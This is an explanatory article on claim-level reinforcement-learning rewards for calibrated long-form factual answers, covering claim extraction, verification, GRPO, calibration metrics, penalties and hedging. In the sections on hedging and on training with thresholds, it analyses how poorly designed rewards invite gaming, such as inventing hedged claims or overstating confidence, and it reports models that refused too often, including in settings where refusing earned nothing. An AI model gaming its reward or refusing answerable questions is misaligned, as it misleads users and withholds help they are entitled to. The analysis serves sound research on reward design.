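# Claim-Level Rewards for Calibrated Factual Long-Form Answers

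## Long answers as lists of claims that can be checked and rewarded

Many questions that people put to large language models call for answers of several paragraphs, such as a biography, the history of a treaty, or the side effects of a drug. These answers contain dozens of factual claims. Some may be false, and the wording often gives the reader no sign of which. One way to reduce such errors is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A claim-level reward is calculated from the separate claims in an answer. It can subtract points for each error and take into account how confidently the model stated each claim. Training then moves the model towards whatever mix of confident claims, hedged claims and omissions scores highest, whether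 or not that mix is honest.

### Why one grade is not enough

Grading an answer as right or wrong works for a sum or a capital city, but Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, showed how badly it fits longer text. They split biographies from three commercial systems into single facts. ChatGPT's biographies contained 34.7 facts on average, about 4.4 per sentence, and 40% of its sentences mixed facts that Wikipedia supported with facts that it did not. A rule that passes only faultless text would give zero to both biographies in one of their illustrations, although Wikipedia supports 66.7% of the facts in one and 10.0% in the other.

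A percentage distinguishes those two biographies, but a single score for the whole answer can't identify which claim was wrong. An answer with four of five facts right scores 80% whether the mistake is the birth year or the university, and whether the model hedged the mistake or stated it flatly.

Averaging confidence over a whole answer can also hide errors in individual claims. Suppose an answer makes four claims, two with a confidence of 0.9 and two with 0.1. If the first two are false and the last two true, the average confidence is 0.5 and half the claims are true, so the answer as a whole looks perfectly calibrated even though the model was confident in the false claims and doubted the true ones. Real models show a milder form of this problem. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) tested seven models on three sets of questions and found that models that seemed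 well calibrated on whole answers were less so on individual claims. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) criticize earlier training methods on these grounds, because a single confidence per answer can't show that a model is certain of a biography's subject but guessing the dates.

As a compromise, *LOVEC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trains models to write a score from 0 to 10 after each sentence, on the grounds that sentences need no further splitting and that people find the result easier to read. The drawback is in the 40% of sentences that are mixed. If a sentence with four facts gets a middling score, the reader can't tell which fact to doubt.

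### From an answer to a reward

In an invented example, someone asks a model for a biography of the botanist Maren Oldquist, and the model could make six claims about her.

| Claim | Content | Chance of being true |
|---|---|---|
| A | Oldquist was a botanist. | 0.98 |
| B | Oldquist was born in Norway. | 0.90 |
| C | Oldquist studied at Uppsala. | 0.75 |
| D | Oldquist joined an expedition to Kamchatka. | 0.60 |
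| E | Oldquist published her first book in 1911. | 0.40 |
| F | Oldquist died in Riga. | 0.10 |

These probabilities are based on what the model could know from its training. Three quarters of the claims for which the model has evidence as good as its evidence for C are true.

Training begins by sampling an answer, called a rollout. Sampling is random, so the same question may produce claims A, B and C in one rollout and A, D and F in the next.

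The second step splits the text into atomic claims, short statements of one fact each. Min and colleagues had a language model draft the list and human annotators revise it, and then built an automatic version. Their method suits biographies, but it leaves pronouns in place, and a search engine can't be used to check a claim about what "she" published. SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) kept the FActScore prompt and added two passes, the first to replace vague references and the second to drop claims not worth checking. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, found both passes slow and costly, and found that the second dropped good claims. They also found that SAFE sometimes split text too finely, so a reward that counted claims would credit the same remark several times. For example, SAFE turned one remark about Longwood House into four claims: that the house is a place, that it is a Napoleonic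 museum, that it is one of the best of these, and that it is one of the best in the world.

The verifier VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, each describing one event or state with the details needed to identify it, and skips advice, opinion and fiction. A language model extracts claims from one sentence at a time. It also sees up to three sentences before and one after, so it can replace pronouns with names in the same step, such as "she" with "Oldquist". Human raters preferred the resulting lists to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons. Liu and Wang avoid extraction during training by having the model list its own claims, with a confidence for each.

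The next step is to find evidence for each claim. FActScore uses Wikipedia, and Min and colleagues state that their labels show whether this source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true in general. SAFE and VeriScore use Google Search. VeriScore submits the claim as the query and keeps the titles, snippets and links of up to ten results.

A language model then compares the claim with those results and labels it. Song and colleagues started with three labels (supported, contradicted, inconclusive) and had people apply them to 320 claims from model answers. The evidence supported 55% of the claims and contradicted only 2.8%; the rest were inconclusive. Because so few were contradicted, they merged the last two labels into one, "unsupported". Most claims that count as wrong are therefore ones for which the search found no proof, and some of these will be true. The task is reasonably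 well defined, since three people who independently labelled 50 claims all agreed on 82% of them.

The fifth step combines the labels into one number, and here the designer has a free hand. FActScore takes precision, the share of claims that the source supports. VeriScore borrows a formula from SAFE that also asks for enough material. Let S be the number of supported claims, T the number of all claims, and K the number expected of a full answer, for which Song and colleagues use the median number of claims that the models they tested made in that domain (26 for biographies). Then:

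precision P = S / T  
recall R = S / K, with a ceiling of 1  
F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

If Oldquist's biography makes four claims, the evidence supports three of them, and K is 6, then precision (P) is 3/4 = 0.75, recall (R) is 3/6 = 0.5, and the score, their harmonic mean, is 0.6. Neither precision nor recall measures whether a claim is relevant to the question.

FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore all began as ways of measuring finished models, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore this way, as its primary metric, run with GPT-5. The obstacle to using such checks during training is time. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) report that the original VeriScore program takes about 2 minutes per answer. They trained on roughly 4,000 questions with four rollouts each, and checking those 16,000 or so answers one after another at that speed would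 take 22 days. They cut the time to under 5 seconds per answer, or about 22 hours in total, by processing all of an answer's sentences, searches and claims in parallel. The verifier ran on 32 H100 processors, compared with 40 for the training itself.

### How GRPO changes the model

The last step uses the reward to update the model. Most recent work on claim-level rewards does this with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training models to solve mathematical problems. An older method, PPO, needs a second network, typically about as large as the model, to predict an answer's reward. GRPO replaces that prediction with the average reward of several answers sampled for the same question. The update then makes answers that score above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

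Suppose that the evidence supports A, B, C and E, and does not support D or F. Take a crude reward of +1 for each supported claim and −1 for each unsupported one, and a group of four rollouts:

| Rollout | Claims stated | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | 3 | +1.5 | +1.00 |
| 2 | A, B, C, D | 2 | +0.5 | +0.33 |
| 3 | A, B | 2 | +0.5 | +0.33 |
| 4 | A, D, F | −1 | −2.5 | −1.67 |

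The average reward is 1.5, and so is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the four rewards spread. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the advantage, shown in the last column. The advantage determines whether training makes a rollout more or less likely, and how strongly. Training keeps these changes small by limiting how much a single update can gain from changing a token's probability, and by penalizing the model for moving far from a reference copy. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 rollouts. Chen and colleagues used groups of four and a variant that omits the division.

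In this standard form, every token of a rollout receives the same advantage. *CalibraRL* (2026), a recent method for teaching models when to abstain, still uses this form. Rollout 2 contains the unsupported claim D but scored above average, so the update makes the words that state D a little more likely. In rollout 4, the update makes the supported claim A less likely. The verifier labeled each claim, but summing the labels into one reward discarded the information about which claims were supported. Over many groups, training still tends to favor leaving D out, because rollout 1, which is rollout 2 without D, is reinforced three times as strongly, but this is a slow way to learn which claim was at fault.

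If all the rollouts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that in this kind of training the model also learns only from confidence values that appear in the rollouts. For example, if the model writes 0.95 beside every claim, GRPO has no instance of 0.60 to reinforce.

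### Measuring confidence claim by claim

Let c be the model's stated confidence in a claim, and let z be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A model is calibrated when, for every value of c, a fraction c of the claims given that confidence are true. If a calibrated model gives 200 claims a confidence of 0.70, about 140 of them should be true.

For the measures below, suppose that the model states all six claims about Oldquist with the chances in the first table, and that A, B, C and E are true.

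Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts claims into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of true claims, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of claims in it. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), a standard reference for the measure, used 15 bins. Six claims allow two at most, above and below 0.5:

ECE = 4/6 × |0.75 − 0.8075| + 2/6 × |0.50 − 0.25| ≈ 0.12

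A perfect score is zero. The model in the example was as honest as it could be but still scores 0.12, because six claims are far too few for the share that are correct to settle near their chances of being correct. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* pools the claims from all answers, and there are typically more than a thousand answers.

The Brier score is the squared difference between c and z, averaged over claims, and lower is better:

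Brier = (0.02² + 0.10² + 0.25² + 0.60² + 0.60² + 0.10²) / 6 ≈ 0.13

Almost all of it comes from D, which was false at 0.60 confidence, and E, which was true at 0.40. Unlike ECE, the Brier score can be computed for a single claim. It is also a proper scoring rule, meaning its expected value is best when the stated confidence equals the true probability, so it is a candidate for a reward.

AUROC measures discrimination, the power of the confidence to tell true claims from false ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim carries a higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one. Four true and two false claims make eight pairs, and only the pair E and D is in the wrong order:

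AUROC = 7/8 = 0.875

Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A model can be calibrated without being able to tell true claims from false ones. The six chances average 0.62. A model that wrote 0.62 beside every claim would be calibrated over many such biographies, but its AUROC would be 0.5, since it would give Oldquist's profession the same chance as her place of death. The expected Brier score is worse for the flat 0.62 (0.24) than for the six separate chances (0.14).

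The same split appears in measurements. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* measured Llama-3-8B-Instruct's confidence in several ways on LongFact, a set of questions on 38 topics. When the model rated its own claims from 0 to 10, the ECE was 0.035 and the AUROC 0.669. When confidence was instead the share of 20 additional sampled answers that agreed with the claim, the ECE worsened to 0.085 but the AUROC improved to 0.773. The first method is therefore better for judging how far to trust the answer overall, and the second for choosing which claims to look up. Liu and Wang report an AUROC of only 0.541 for their base model on FactBench, a collection of hard questions from real users, so its confidence was nearly useless for finding errors on that set.

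In Oldquist's biography, an answer that states all six claims contains 3.73 true claims and 2.27 false ones on average. Stating only A and B gives an average of 1.88 true and 0.12 false, but omits C, which has a 75% chance of being true. A third answer states all six and gives the death in Riga a confidence of 0.10, which is honest, though few readers would miss that claim. Different rewards favour different answers, and we can compare them by working out which of the six claims the model should state, and with what confidence, to maximise each reward on average.

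## Penalties for false claims and credit for hedging or omitting

The simplest reward for a long answer counts the correct claims and ignores the false ones. Each claim adds its chance of being true to the expected total, so all six claims about Oldquist are worth stating, even the death in Riga, which adds only 0.10. Tests that mark short answers right or wrong create the same incentive, and the case for penalties is easier to follow there.

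### Why marking for correctness rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues set out the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), first circulated as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI. They define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence, and they explain in four steps why hallucinations persist.

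Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word of a large body of text, produces errors even if the text contains none. A language model can serve as a classifier that labels a statement valid when the model gives it a probability above some cut-off. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's rate of false statements is at least about twice this classifier's error rate. The classifier makes few errors on spelling, which follows patterns, but more on birthdays, which don't. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof assumes that the model is roughly calibrated, as pretrained models tend to be, and it doesn't cover models that have had further training.

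Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but the usual scoring doesn't reward declining. If a test awards 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, an answer with probability p of being correct earns p points on average, and "I don't know" earns 0. Some answer always has at least a small chance of being right, so declining is never the best choice. For example, guessing a birthday at random from 365 days earns 1/365 of a point on average.

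Most influential tests use this marking scheme. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests from four popular leaderboards and found that only one, WildBench, offered any credit for admitting ignorance. In WildBench, language models grade replies to real user chats on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, "I don't know" could still score 3 or 4, below a reply with factual errors at 5 or 6.

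Developers choose training data, architectures and algorithms partly by test scores. Guessing raises those scores, so the options they choose tend to produce models that keep guessing.

On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined 63.2%. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead, although it made nearly four times as many errors. If a correct answer earned one point, an error lost one, and declining scored zero, o4-mini would average −0.56 per question and GPT-5-mini −0.05. A model that declined every question would score 0, higher than both.

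Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing errors and stating the scoring rule in the question itself. They tested the idea on four models with a simple check against errors, in which the model answers twice, compares the answers, and declines if they disagree. The table gives accuracy on SimpleQA.

| Model | Marking not stated | Same, with check | Marking stated | Same, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
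| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.47 |

When the prompt left out the marking scheme, the check reduced errors but lowered accuracy in all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would drop the check. With the marking scheme in the prompt, the check raised the average score at every penalty tested. At zero penalty, part of this reversal comes from a change in the check itself, because the prompt told the models never to decline and the check instead picked the better of the two answers.

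### Objections to the argument

Nobody has yet measured how much of the problem the incentive explains. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, a model that can't retrieve the fact and a reward for not declining, but do not separate them empirically. Vempala, a co-author, calls the work "entirely theoretical" in his talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The experiments in the *Nature* article vary only how already trained models are prompted and marked. Testing whether leaderboards lead to guessing would mean training the same model under different marking schemes.

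*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) disputes the assumption, on which the whole approach depends, that a model has some access to its own uncertainty. Without that access, a penalty can make a model decline more often but can't help it choose which questions to decline. The evidence suggests that models have partial access. Agreement between repeated samples separated true from false claims fairly well on LongFact, while an untrained model's stated confidence barely beat chance on FactBench. Training can also improve the signal. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small model for accurate confidence on mathematics problems alone. Its AUROC on SimpleQA rose from 0.561 to 0.704, though it still answered only about 6% of the SimpleQA questions correctly.

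That last figure supports another point in *Incentives or Ontology?*, that rewards do not supply a model with facts. The two sides disagree less on this than they seem to. OpenAI's summary of the 2025 version, *Why language models hallucinate*, accepts that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find. It argues only that hallucinations are avoidable, since a model can decline to answer.

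Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* objects on commercial grounds that users want confident answers to any question, and that working out whether to answer takes more computation than guessing. The check in the *Nature* experiment supports the point about computation, since it needs two answers and a comparison for every question. Reinforcement learning moves most of this computation into training, after which the model can decline to answer without a second attempt, but it doesn't change what users prefer.

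### How a penalty sets a threshold

Kalai and colleagues choose the penalty so that it matches a level of confidence, t, below which the model should decline. A correct answer earns 1, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t). For an answer with a chance p of being correct, the expected score is:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive when p is greater than the threshold t, so the model does better by answering above the threshold and declining below it. A threshold of 0.5 needs a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.75 a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 0.9 a penalty of 9.

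Awarding 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for declining leads to the same choice. Kalai and colleagues prefer this version in prompts because people grasp it more easily. If declining earns 75% credit, a guess is worth making only if it is more than 75% likely to be correct. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses another equivalent form, which subtracts t from the score of every answer given. At a threshold of 0.85, a correct answer scores 0.15, a wrong one scores −0.85, and declining scores 0. The expected score for answering is p − t. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) traces the rule to Chow's 1970 work on when a classifier should reject a case.

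No single threshold suits every question, because some false claims do more harm than others. Kalai and colleagues compare a made-up expansion of an acronym, which does little harm, with a made-up capacity limit for an elevator.

### A fixed cost for every claim

The version that deducts from the reward for each answer applies directly to long text. Let ε be a fixed amount deducted for each claim stated, and let z again be 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. The reward for the answer is the sum of (z − ε) over the claims it states. A claim with probability p of being true adds p − ε on average, so it is worth including when p is above the threshold ε.

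For Oldquist's biography, raising the cost removes claims from the bottom of the list:

| Cost ε | Equivalent penalty for a false claim | Claims worth stating | Expected true | Expected false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | A to F | 3.73 | 2.27 |
| 0.5 | 1 | A to D | 3.23 | 0.77 |
| 0.7 | 2.33 | A to C | 2.63 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 4 | A and B | 1.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 19 | A | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Because the reward is a sum, the model can decide on each claim separately, even if claims tend to be wrong together. Suppose a seventh claim named Oldquist's professor at Uppsala. If she never studied there, claim C and the new claim are both false, but the expected reward still depends only on each claim's own chance of being true.

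The crude reward of +1 or −1 in the GRPO example is this reward with ε = 0.5 and every value doubled. Its threshold is therefore 0.5, so claim D, at 0.60, is worth stating. Training in that example tended to make the model less likely to state D, because the evidence happened not to support it. This is consistent with the threshold, because repeated training on the Oldquist question can teach the model that this particular claim is unsupported, while the behaviour that generalises to questions about other people comes from training on many claims for which the model has equally good evidence. Six in ten of those claims are true, so the average update favours stating them.

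Multiplying the whole reward by a constant doesn't move the threshold, but it can matter once a designer adds other terms. At ε = 0.9, a correct claim scores 0.1 and a false one scores −0.9. The penalty version of the same rule multiplies these scores by ten, to 1 and −9. If the designer adds a relevance bonus of up to 1 point, the full bonus is worth as much as ten correct claims in the first version but only one in the second.

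Giving the model credit for declining is harder with claims than with test questions. On a test, the examiner fixes the number of questions, so the model can earn that credit only once per question. In a biography, the model chooses how many claims to make, and there is no limit to what it could leave out. A reward can give credit for omissions only if somebody first lists the claims that the answer could have contained. The fixed deduction needs no such list, because an omitted claim earns exactly 0. It also makes silence the best answer when every available claim falls below ε, so a model that knew almost nothing about Oldquist would gain by declining the whole question.

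### A middle option for uncertain claims

Leaving out every claim below the threshold loses information. Claim D has a 60% chance of being true, and a reader might want to know that Oldquist may have joined an expedition to Kamchatka. Omission can also damage the text. Wu and colleagues considered replacing single claims with "I don't know" but found that the result was often incoherent, because the steps of a mathematical solution depend on one another. Instead, they had the model write the full solution and highlight the steps it doubted.

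A reward can make room for hedges by giving them smaller stakes. Suppose that a plain assertion earns 1 if true and −3 if false, a hedged claim earns 0.5 if true and −0.5 if false, and an omitted claim earns 0. (This assumes that the verifier can recognize a hedge; how people read such wording is a separate question.) The expected payoffs are then:

assert: p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3  
hedge: 0.5p − 0.5(1 − p) = p − 0.5  
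omit: 0

| Claim | Chance of being true | Assert | Hedge | Omit | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (botanist) | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0 | assert |
| B (Norway) | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | assert |
| C (Uppsala) | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0 | hedge |
| D (Kamchatka) | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.10 | 0 | hedge |
| E (1911) | 0.40 | −1.40 | −0.10 | 0 | omit |
| F (Riga) | 0.10 | −2.60 | −0.40 | 0 | omit |

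Hedging is better than omission above p = 0.5. Assertion is better than hedging once 4p − 3 exceeds p − 0.5, which happens above p = 0.83. Without the option to hedge, assertion would be better than omission above p = 0.75, so the option also leads the model to hedge claims between 0.75 and 0.83 that it would otherwise have stated flatly.

Suppose a designer gives every hedged claim a flat 0.5, true or false, to encourage humility. Claims A and B still earn more when asserted, at 0.92 and 0.60. Each of the other four earns more as a hedge than in any other form, including the death in Riga, which is false nine times out of ten. The expected total rises from 1.87 to 3.52. The model could raise it further by inventing hedged claims, such as "Oldquist may have kept bees", each of which would earn another 0.5.

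If an option earns a when the claim is true and b when it is false, its expected reward is b + (a − b)p, where p is the claim's chance of being true. Plotted against p, this is a straight line, and the model does best by choosing the option whose line is highest at the claim's p. Omission always earns zero and a flat credit for hedging is also constant, so both lines are horizontal. If the credit is positive, hedging always earns more than omission and the model should never leave anything out; if it is negative, hedging always earns less and the model should never hedge. No flat amount can therefore make the model hedge claim C and omit claim F. To keep worthless claims out of the answer, every way of stating a claim has to earn a negative reward when the claim is false.

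Smaller stakes alone do not make hedging worthwhile either. If a hedge has half the payoffs of an assertion, it earns 0.5 or −1.5. Its expected reward, 2p − 1.5, crosses zero at p = 0.75, as the assertion's does. Above that point assertion earns more, and below it omission does. In general, let an assertion earn 1 or −λ and a hedge h or −g, with h less than 1. The hedge beats omission when p is above g/(g + h), and the assertion beats omission when p is above λ/(1 + λ). Hedging is the best choice for some claims only if the hedge's threshold is lower, which simplifies to g/h < λ. The ratio of the loss when false to the gain when true must therefore be smaller for a hedge than for an assertion. With the payoffs in the table, the ratio is 1 for the hedge and 3 for the assertion.

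A designer can add more grades of hedging, each with its own line. In the limit, averaging over all thresholds gives a reward for stating the probability as a number.

### Telling the model how much an error costs

In the rewards described so far, the designer fixes the threshold before training. Wu and colleagues, mostly from ByteDance's AI research group, Seed, tried to train a more flexible model that adjusts to a threshold given in the prompt, so that a novelist and a doctor could use the same system.

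They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with about 4 billion parameters, with GRPO on mathematics problems. For each problem they drew a threshold t at random between 0 and 1. They described the scoring rule in the prompt and used the same rule as the reward: 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a loss of t/(1 − t) for a mistake. They then tested the model on problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, at several points in the first 60 training steps and with different values of t in the prompt.

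The model learned to refuse more often, but its refusal and error rates barely changed with the threshold t given in the prompt. At t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty and refusing has no benefit, it still refused too often, and its accuracy was often lower than that of a model trained on correctness alone. Near the strictest setting, it still gave some wrong answers. Errors became rarer during training, but the ratio of correct to wrong answers did not improve as t rose.

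Wu and colleagues attribute the noisy training signal to the random thresholds. The size of the penalties may also help explain the refusals at t = 0. When t is 0.99, the penalty for a mistake is 99 points, and the average of t/(1 − t) over all thresholds between 0 and 1 is infinite. A model that ignored the stated threshold would therefore do best by refusing whenever it had any doubt. Standard GRPO softens these extremes by dividing by the standard deviation, so the penalties can be only part of the explanation. The experiment was also preliminary, using a small model and whole answers in mathematics, and it doesn't rule out that longer training or a narrower range of penalties would work.

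*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reported similar results, though. It trained models on logic puzzles, mathematics and medical questions with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −λ for a mistake. Models that each trained with one fixed penalty did better than a single model that had to adapt to a varying penalty. This is fairly encouraging for claim-level rewards, since with a fixed ε the model has to learn only one threshold.

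Models that have had no such training also respond weakly to stated penalties. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) asked a range of models questions from three tests, from school mathematics to expert-level problems, and varied the stated penalty for an error. Up to a penalty of 5, the models' decisions largely matched the best policy. At penalties of 10 or more, they still answered almost every question, though the best policy was to decline most of them.

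The four models in the *Nature* experiment were more responsive, declining more often as the threshold rose in all cases but one. But they still declined far too rarely. Without the extra check, all four had negative average scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. Wording may account for some of the difference between the studies. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* cites an experiment called I-CALM, in which models reacted far more to a reward for declining than to a penalty for errors, and Kalai and colleagues used the reward wording. However, Kalai and colleagues also ran a small trial with the penalty wording, and it gave similar scores.

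Separating the decision from the answer appears to help. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* reports better results from applying a threshold to the model's stated confidence afterwards than from leaving the decision to the model. Wu and colleagues took this approach after their first attempt failed, training the model to state a probability and using a simple rule to compare it with t.

### Training on long answers with credit for refusal

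In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B and Xiaomi's MiMo-7B with a small reward for refusing to answer short questions and a strict reward for long answers. On short questions, a correct answer scored 1, a refusal 0.1, a wrong answer 0, and an unreadable answer −0.2. By the rule above, the model should answer whenever its chance of being correct exceeds 0.1, a very low threshold.

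Even so, refusals became common on hard questions. After training, Qwen3-4B's wrong answers on SimpleQA fell from 70.6% to 13.0%, and its correct answers fell from 2.7% to 1.8%. It answered so few correctly that refusing most of these questions was the right choice even at a threshold of 0.1. On TriviaQA, an easier set, its correct answers rose from 33.7% to 45.4% and its wrong ones fell from 65.9% to 28.9%.

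The models learned to refuse before they learned to answer more questions correctly. During the first 40 training steps, MiMo's error rate on TriviaQA fell steeply while its accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy began to rise only after the error rate had levelled off.

For long answers, a verifier model split the text into claims and checked each against reference documents. Some training questions came with a long text for the answering model to use, and the verifier checked the claims against that text. For the others, which Wang and colleagues built from TriviaQA, only the verifier saw the documents. An answer earned 1 if every claim had support and 0 otherwise, minus up to 0.2 for thin content and up to 0.2 for faulty formatting. Unlike a fixed penalty per claim, this rule takes away the full point for a single unsupported claim. If the claims about Oldquist are independent, an answer with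 only claim A has a 0.98 chance of passing. Adding B and C lowers that to 0.66, and the loss of 0.32 exceeds the maximum deduction for thin content. An answer with all six claims would pass less than 2% of the time.

The formula for long answers has no separate reward for refusing, but a refusal makes no claims and therefore no unsupported ones. Wang and colleagues count it as fully correct when they evaluate the models. If the training reward is read literally, it also treats a refusal as fully correct, so a refusal would receive about 0.8 after the 0.2 deduction for thin content. That is slightly more than 0.78, the expected reward for an answer with only claim A after the same deduction.

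After training, Qwen3-4B refused about 30% of the questions taken from FActScore, and MiMo refused about 20%. Wang and colleagues interpret this as caution carried over from the short questions, although the reward for long answers could also have caused it. Their results don't show how often the models refuse questions they could have answered. The two tests of refusal included only unanswerable questions, on which a model that refused everything would score 100%.

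The remaining answers became shorter and more accurate. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B with the training version that Wang and colleagues adopted, in which the model also summarizes its reasoning for the verifier. The last two columns are the number of claims multiplied by the share that were correct and by the share that were false.

| Questions | Stage | Claims per answer | Share correct | Correct claims | False claims |
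|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | before | 16.6 | 28.7% | 4.8 | 11.8 |
| FActScore | after | 8.0 | 75.7% | 6.1 | 1.9 |
| LongFact | before | 22.6 | 89.9% | 20.3 | 2.3 |
| LongFact | after | 14.7 | 97.3% | 14.3 | 0.4 |

On the FActScore biographies, where most of the original model's claims were false, the trained model made far fewer false claims and slightly more correct ones. On LongFact, the original model was already about 90% accurate, and training removed about two false claims from the average answer, but also six correct ones.

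## Rewarding the confidence stated for each claim

A model can also write a probability beside each claim. A reader who needs near-certainty can then ignore everything below 0.95, while a reader looking for leads can follow up a claim marked 0.60. This works only if the model reports its actual confidence, so training needs a reward whose expected value is highest when it does.

### Why an honest number earns the most

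Let c again be the stated confidence, z the outcome (1 or 0) and p the chance that the claim is true. Under a proper scoring rule, the expected reward is highest at c = p, whatever p is.

The most obvious reward fails this test. Suppose the model loses the distance between c and z, so that a claim stated at 0.6 costs 0.4 if true and 0.6 if false. The expected loss is:

p(1 − c) + (1 − p)c = p + (1 − 2p)c

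This is a straight line in c, so the loss is smallest at either 0 or 1. The model does best by stating 1 when p is above 0.5 and 0 when p is below 0.5. For claim D, honestly stating 0.60 loses 0.48 on average, while stating 1 loses only 0.40. Training on this reward would push the model to present claims A to D as certainly true and E and F as certainly false.

The Brier score squares the distance, which is enough to fix the problem. The expected loss becomes:

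p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term is the same whatever number the model states, and (c − p)² is zero only at c = p.

For a claim stated with confidence c, the log score gives a reward of ln c if the claim is true and ln(1 − c) if it is false. If the claim has probability p of being true, the expected reward is p ln c + (1 − p) ln(1 − c). Its slope with respect to c is p/c − (1 − p)/(1 − c), which is positive when c is below p and negative when c is above p, so the expected reward peaks at c = p.

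Both scores make honesty the best policy, but they differ greatly in what a confident error costs:

| Stated confidence | Brier loss if false | Log loss if false | Brier loss if true | Log loss if true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.30 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.61 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite | 0 | 0 |

Raising the confidence in a false claim from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 0.17 to the Brier loss and 2.30 to the log loss. If the model states claim B at 0.99 when the claim has a 0.90 chance of being true, the exaggeration raises the expected Brier loss by about 0.008 and the expected log loss by about 0.14. Random variation between rollouts could easily hide a difference of 0.008, so the model probably learns little from the Brier score about the gap between 0.90 and 0.99.

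### What clipping the log score costs

Because the log loss has no upper limit, one false claim stated with complete certainty would outweigh everything else in training. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, therefore clip the confidence, treating anything above 0.999 as 0.999 and anything below 0.001 as 0.001. The largest possible loss is then 6.9. (The formula they print for wrong answers would still give an infinite loss at c = 1, but their text describes a clip at both ends.)

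Clipping removes the model's incentive to distinguish a chance of 0.999 from one of 0.99999. Bani-Harouni and colleagues consider this negligible, and for a biography it is. The clip matters more when the model has only a coarse scale. Their model writes a whole number from 0 to 10, where 10 means complete certainty, so the clip alone determines the penalty for a wrong 10. With a clip at 0.001, writing 10 gives a higher expected reward than writing 9 when the claim's chance of being true is above 0.978. With a clip at one in a million, the threshold is 0.991. Claim A, at 0.98, should therefore get a 10 under the first clip and a 9 under the second. Under the Brier score, 10 is the better choice from 0.95 upwards.

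### Averaging over every threshold

A fixed penalty ε for each claim sets a single threshold. Wu and colleagues first tried to train a model on thresholds given in the prompt. After that failed, they combined all such thresholds into a single reward for a stated probability.

Suppose the model states confidence c before anyone has chosen the threshold t. A simple rule then treats the claim as stated if c is at least t and as omitted otherwise. A stated claim scores z − t and an omitted one scores 0, as with the fixed cost. If every t between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the average score is:

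∫₀ᶜ (z − t) dt = cz − c²/2

Wu and colleagues use stakes twice as large (1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for declining), which gives a reward of 2cz − c². Since z is either 0 or 1, this equals z − (c − z)², which is one point for being correct minus the Brier loss.

Overstating confidence lowers the expected score under this average. If the model writes 0.80 for claim D instead of 0.60, the rule also states the claim at thresholds t between 0.60 and 0.80, where the expected score, 0.60 − t, is negative. Understating confidence also lowers the expected score, because the rule then leaves the claim out at thresholds where stating it has a positive expected score. Both results hold even if some thresholds count for more than others, as long as every threshold has some weight.

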